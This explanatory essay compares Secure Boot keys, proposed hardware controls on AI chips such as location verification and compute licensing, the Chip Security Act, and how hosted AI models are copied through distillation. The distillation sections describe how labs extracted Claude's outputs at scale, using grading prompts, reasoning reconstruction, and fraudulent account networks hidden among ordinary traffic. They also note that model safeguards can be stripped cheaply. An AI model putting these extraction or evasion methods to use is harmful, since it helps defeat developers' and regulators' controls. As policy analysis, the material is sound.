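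To sign the altered program, an attacker needs the secret key, 7. It is easy to find here because 33 is 3 times 11, and the key follows from those two factors. The public keys in Secure Boot contain a number about 617 digits long, and nobody is known to have factored one like it.

A clean room does not give a competitor the secret key, because the key is not in the PC. The competitor can describe the check completely and write firmware that performs it, as several companies have. Watching a PC accept and refuse a million programs would reveal the rule and the public key, but neither lets anyone sign a program that other people's PCs will accept. Nintendo's lock-out chip gave rivals more to study, because every authorised cartridge contained a program that satisfied the console.

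### Why PC makers accept Microsoft's keys

UEFI lets a manufacturer install any keys, so Microsoft's position depends on Windows. Starting with Windows 8 in 2012, Microsoft certified a new PC only if it had Secure Boot switched on and Microsoft's keys installed. Windows 11 officially requires a PC capable of Secure Boot. Customers expect Windows to start, and accepting the keys is little burden to a manufacturer. It even saves work, because a graphics card has its own start-up code, and PCs of every brand accept Microsoft's signature on that code.

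Most of the big Linux distributors, which offer a competing operating system, had Microsoft sign a small program called shim instead of asking each manufacturer to add their keys as well. Shim contains the distributor's public key and uses it to check the rest of the system, so the distributor can release new versions without returning to Microsoft each time.

Owners can usually override this. In 2012 Microsoft required makers of PCs with Intel or AMD processors to let owners turn Secure Boot off and install their own keys. In 2015 it made the off switch optional, though most PCs still have one. It allowed no off switch on tablets that ran Windows RT, a version of Windows for Arm processors. Those tablets sold badly, mainly because they could not run existing Windows programs.

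Microsoft can also withdraw its approval of a boot program. In August 2024 a Windows update revoked some older Linux boot programs, and a number of PCs with both Windows and Linux installed could no longer start Linux. Microsoft had meant to exempt such PCs. Owners could start Linux again by turning Secure Boot off. Few people change that setting, so Secure Boot works well enough against malware, but it would be a poor way to enforce a rule that owners wanted to avoid.

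### The certificates that expired in 2026

PCs hold Microsoft's public keys in certificates, files that identify a key's owner and have an expiry date. The certificates in most PCs dated from 2011. Two expired in June 2026, and the one for the Windows boot program expired in October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023 and distributed them mostly through Windows updates, but some older PCs first needed new firmware from a manufacturer that might no longer support them.

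A PC that missed the replacement keys still starts, because Secure Boot firmware normally ignores the old keys' end date and keeps accepting programs that Microsoft signed with them. But the PC cannot accept programs signed only with the new keys, so it stops getting fixes for its boot program and additions to its list of revoked software.

The expiry therefore gave Microsoft no way to shut down old PCs. Microsoft needed millions of owners and dozens of manufacturers to accept new keys to keep the control it already had. For an approval to lapse, the device must be built to check the date and stop working once the approval expires, and some researchers have proposed this for AI chips.

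### What an AI chip could check

Nvidia's data-centre chips already have much of what such controls would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with signed firmware, and can produce signed reports on its configuration, a process called attestation. The buyer cannot replace Nvidia's key.

From 2014, Nvidia's new graphics cards required signed firmware for some functions, including raising the chip's clock speed. So for years a free driver written by volunteers ran those cards at a fraction of full speed, even though the volunteers were skilled at working out undocumented hardware. The driver became much faster on newer cards after Nvidia released firmware that it could use.

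The April 2026 paper rates 20 ways of governing through hardware on a four-point scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", goes mostly to measures that need nothing from the chip, such as export controls and inspections. Mechanisms rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" are only concepts.

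| Control | What the chip must do | What exists | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Sign a quick reply to a distant server | Demonstrations on H100s | Near-term in software; requires R&D to resist serious tampering |
| Usage reporting | Count its operations and sign the total | Counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Licensed operation | Verify a signed licence, and stop or slow down when it runs out | Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to resist a government |
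| Joint control | Wait for several parties' signatures before a large training run | No prototype | Speculative |

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A location check works because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key, to show which chip is answering, and sends it back. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay.

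Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would not work because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Timed replies are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not always from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, which matters because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

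Adding the check to existing designs looks fairly easy. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports demonstrations on H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update and that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. It quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who did not think the update would be much work. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

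CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It also compares timed replies with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Still, the report argues that the shortcomings of timed replies have had too little attention. It predicts that they will produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, and it would keep inspectors to follow up the leads.

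Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for every chip's intended location, even after resale, and having an independent organisation run the servers.

People have defeated firmware restrictions on many kinds of device. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to an AI chip might be able to extract its keys. They suggest identifying chips by small physical differences instead, which worked in up to 100 percent of cases in small tests. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that inspectors need to be able to tell when someone has tampered with a chip, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, even if they cannot make tampering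 impossible.

### Counting and licensing calculations

Governments can already learn a good deal about AI computing from cloud companies, whose billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records do not cover a company that runs its own chips. Measuring that company's computing would require chips that keep a count their owner cannot alter. The H100 already counts its operations, but firmware can access the counters, and *Hardware-Level Governance* ranks them as the weakest of three possible designs against someone determined to cheat.

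Licensed operation would limit the number of operations a chip can perform, as well as counting them. A regulator could sign licences that each let one H100 perform 10²¹ operations. The chip would verify the signature with a built-in public key, count down as it worked, and stop at zero until it received another licence. At 40 percent of its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would use up a licence in about 29 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra obligations, would need 10,000 licences, so a developer could hardly hide the run from the regulator that issued them.

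The circuits would take up little room. Petrie has designed a security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Spreading 10,000 copies of the block across an H100 would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the chip's 80 billion. In a different scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed, so a one-day job would take more than three months.

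Nvidia has already sold a chip designed to slow down for a use it did not want. The RTX 3060, a gaming card released in 2021, had a limit in its driver and firmware that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. AI training is harder to recognize because it varies much more than Ethereum mining, which is one well-known calculation. Software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model from signs such as power use, but no one has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

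*Hardware-Level Governance* estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If Nvidia started now, metering would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The paper points out that chip production may no longer be concentrated enough by then for a metering requirement to work.

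### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software was optional and could read a chip's condition but not change its settings. In the same announcement, Nvidia denied that its chips had tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

A program on the customer's server collects measurements from each chip, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, its service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. It does not by itself show where the chip is, which would require something like timing its reply. Signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100 or H200.

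On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips when US export officials audit them, and that it covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a starting date, a list of chips or a penalty for refusing. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

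A smuggler will not install monitoring software on a stolen chip. But if someone compares purchases with reports, auditors will have a reason to visit a company that bought 1,000 chips and reports on only 800.

Customers may accept the software for much the same reason PC makers accepted Microsoft's keys. New US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites a sales executive at a reseller with an office in Malaysia, who said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

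### The Chip Security Act

The bill that would require location checks dates from May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

In early December 2026 it was not yet law. Congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, the MATCH Act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports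 that his was the last approval the leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The bill requires less of the chip than its opponents sometimes suggest. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the draft: facility inspections, companies' own statements, and timed signals from the chip. Only the timed signals require a chip that can respond. Faisal describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

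According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version's location rule would start 180 days after enactment. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further measures, including ways to verify what a chip is used for, and could require some of them within the next two years. If Congress passed that version this month, location checks would begin in mid-2027 and other controls could follow by the end of 2029. The defence bill may change these terms.

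### Whether a location check is a backdoor

Nvidia has argued against building government controls into its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the same objection to location features. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible.

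The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia would not have to build a kill switch, but the passage would not stop it from building one or stop a later Congress from requiring one.

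The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him "of course we can do this" during technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require some of its own customers to use location software.

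The security objection has more force against some controls than others. A chip that signs replies to a server gives attackers one more function to search for flaws, but chips that use Fleet Intelligence already send signed reports to an outside service. An off-switch is much riskier, because anyone who stole the licensing key, or found a flaw in how chips check it, might be able to stop data centres in many countries at once. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that another government could turn off.

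### Buying a chip without the check

A rival chipmaker cannot forge Nvidia's signature, but a buyer who wants to avoid the control only needs a chip that doesn't check for a signature. Linux distributors went to Microsoft for a signature because most PCs check for it, but they don't need anyone's permission on a computer without Secure Boot.

The Chip Security Act would cover advanced American chips, so an overseas customer could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD, but could by buying from Huawei if Huawei had enough chips to sell. If Chinese production grew, the signing keys would stay secret, but a smaller share of the world's chips would require firmware signed with them.

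Distrust could speed this up. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips can do either, but a law requiring tracking would make the first claim partly true of future chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite. It argues that officials will approve more exports if they can check where chips are, which would leave fewer countries looking for a Chinese alternative.

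As with rules carried by CUDA, buyers will probably tolerate a mild control more readily than a burdensome one. A company in Malaysia loses little by proving that its chips are in Malaysia, and it may get them sooner. If the same chips needed a monthly licence from Washington, the company might think it safer to buy a slower chip that didn't need one.

The act would apply to new exports, not to chips already in use. A firmware update could add a location check to older models, but only if their owners installed it, and people running smuggled chips have no reason to do so.

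## AI models: copying from the outside

Many companies build products on AI models that they reach over the internet. A travel site, for instance, sends a customer's question to OpenAI's servers and displays the answer. The site never holds a copy of the model, so OpenAI can end the site's access at any moment without special hardware. If nobody could copy the leading models, their developers could set rules for everyone who builds on them.

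A competitor might copy the format customers use to send requests, the model's abilities, or its exact parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces). The format is easy to copy, while copying the abilities takes months. A competitor can hardly get the parameters of a large model without stealing the file.

### Switching to another provider

OpenAI's request format became a common standard, and many other providers accept it, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. A law firm's program, for example, can use the same format to ask any of them for a summary of a contract.

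| Part of the request | To OpenAI | To Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Address | OpenAI's server | Moonshot's server |
| Access key | From the firm's OpenAI account | From its Moonshot account |
| Model name | `gpt-5.5` | `kimi-k2.6` |
| Text | "Summarise this contract", then the contract | The same |
| Maximum length of the answer | 300 tokens | The same |

Once the firm has a Moonshot account and key, it only has to change the address and the model name. The answer comes back in the same format, so the rest of the program can stay as it is. OpenAI does not appear to have sued anyone for copying the format, and the Supreme Court's ruling on Java would make such a suit risky.

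Customers can also use Anthropic's software without its models. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach kept Anthropic's coding agent and its existing configuration but sent the requests to a Moonshot model through a routing service.

A BIOS printer routine either prints the letter A or fails, but two models that use the same format may summarise the same contract quite differently. The law firm may have spent months wording its instructions to suit the first model and would have to test them again on the second. That testing accounts for most of the cost of switching, which falls as the second model's abilities approach the first's.

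### Distillation and the clean room

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends thousands or millions of prompts to a stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes some variations on distillation that competitors used on Claude. They had it grade answers to get scores they could train against. They also asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

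Distillation resembles clean-room work because both reproduce what the original does without copying its internals. But Phoenix's clean room kept IBM's code away from the programmer. Distillation trains a new model directly on the original's outputs, so nobody has to understand the original or write a specification.

Copyright gives the provider little protection. A model's outputs contain none of its parameters, and US law may not protect text that a model wrote. The provider has a clearer claim for breach of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. An American court held World Programming liable for a similar breach.

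But a lab can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct requests. A buyer who never opened an account may never have accepted the provider's terms.

Unlike Phoenix, which could work from a printed manual, a distiller has to return to the provider for each new model. Anthropic released one while MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was distilling Claude. Within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

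### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI complained first, in a memo to a House committee on 12 February that accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests behind third-party services and written code to collect outputs automatically.

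Anthropic followed on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes the next accusation, which Anthropic made in a June letter to two senators. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a much larger figure that Anthropic gave in September.

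| Anthropic's accusation | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

The June campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could make that many requests, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts. In one case, a network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

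Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests. The number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved anyone's model.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and none of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

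*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that other critics found Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because AI developers train on copyrighted work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The criticism has some merit, but it does not address whether the factual claim is true.

Moonshot's case became the most contested. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

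After a White House official accused Kimi of copying from Anthropic, a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But eWeek mentions that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, so it must have been available before then, which weakens the employee's reply. Even so, a few weeks would have been enough time to use Fable 5 only in a late stage of K3's training.

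The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one detail cannot be right, because the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025.

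### The legal response

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued over these campaigns. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains why existing American law is poorly suited to them. Prosecutors can seldom use the computer-fraud statute against people abroad, and a provider suing over trade secrets would have to connect particular outputs to a rival's abilities. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that export controls do not cover distillation at scale either.

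In April the White House promised to share intelligence about foreign campaigns with American developers. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further by punishing foreign distillers with sanctions and export controls. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, but Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging its enactment in mid-November. A separate bill from October would have the government write guidance on resisting distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

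Providers can act without a new law. The three agencies advise them to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, which would make the answers less useful for training. But a provider may wrongly suspect an honest customer, who would then unknowingly pay for worse answers.

### How far behind the open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and uses it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its previous study.

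The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, had scored 153.5, so by raw scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading developers do not always release their best models.

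Most of the later measurements cover the GLM models of Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, ran their own tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings up to October.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
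|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best available in September | Working out furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lags in the table are calculated from the models' release dates. The results agree fairly well given how different the methods are. Followers today are about as fast as Phoenix, which took six months to match the PC AT, although a leading model costs far more to build than a BIOS.

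### What a developer can still control after publication

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone who has downloaded the files can give copies to others, and every existing copy would still work if Moonshot took the files off its website.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on China, compares this with the Huawei equipment that American phone companies had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. An inspector could find a radio on a tower, but a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees also say that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

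The developer keeps any copyright it has and can attach a licence. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Well-known companies will probably comply with such terms, but criminals will not. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which could affect future releases but not files already abroad.

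### What a provider can enforce on a hosted model

A provider that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers has more control than IBM ever had over the PC. It can read every request, refuse some kinds of request, ask for proof of identity, and close an account. It can also change the rules for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it restricted Fable 5 in June, whereas IBM could not alter a BIOS chip it had already sold.

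A developer's rules about who may use its model are harder to enforce. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, yet it attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba alone. Tighter limits on the best models may have helped. With one exception, the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos, though Fable was available for only part of the roughly eight months the report covers.

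The provider also cannot see what customers do with the answers. It can enforce a rule against writing malicious code, because the code passes through its servers, but it would find it much harder to check that a bank has a person review every loan refusal, because the review happens at the bank.

No single firm dominates the use of models, so a customer who dislikes one provider's rule can switch to another leading provider. The customer can also switch to an open-weight model. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks may widen the difference between closed and open models. It applies to certain closed models but reportedly not to open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

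### Whether the cost of training protects the leaders

Frontier developers could be a chokepoint because few companies can afford to train the newest models, and limits on access to chips keep the number down. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and that followers' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extract from American models. If so, the leaders could slow their followers by guarding their outputs better. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is consistent with it.

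A follower seems to need much less computing than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Their index scores were 150.0 and 148.2, so Kimi K2.5 came close with about an eleventh of the computing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three a year, they would explain only about a 1.7-fold reduction over that time. Distillation might explain some of the rest, but so might errors in the estimates, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

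One follower that publishes its parameters is enough to give every customer an alternative, much as Phoenix did for PC makers. But Phoenix made money from its BIOS, while the House committees say the leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. If that support ended, or Beijing stopped them from publishing their best models, the gap could widen again.

Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how well they would do without the outputs of American models. Even if the labs depend heavily on those outputs, a frontier developer's control over any given ability now seems to last only about four to seven months. A provider that released a model in January with an unwelcome condition could expect customers to find a similar model without the condition between May and August. It could keep enforcing the condition on customers who always need the newest model, though most businesses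 don't always need it.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable when the ability is dangerous. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of what it could do in cyberattacks. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. Software companies had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a similar tool.
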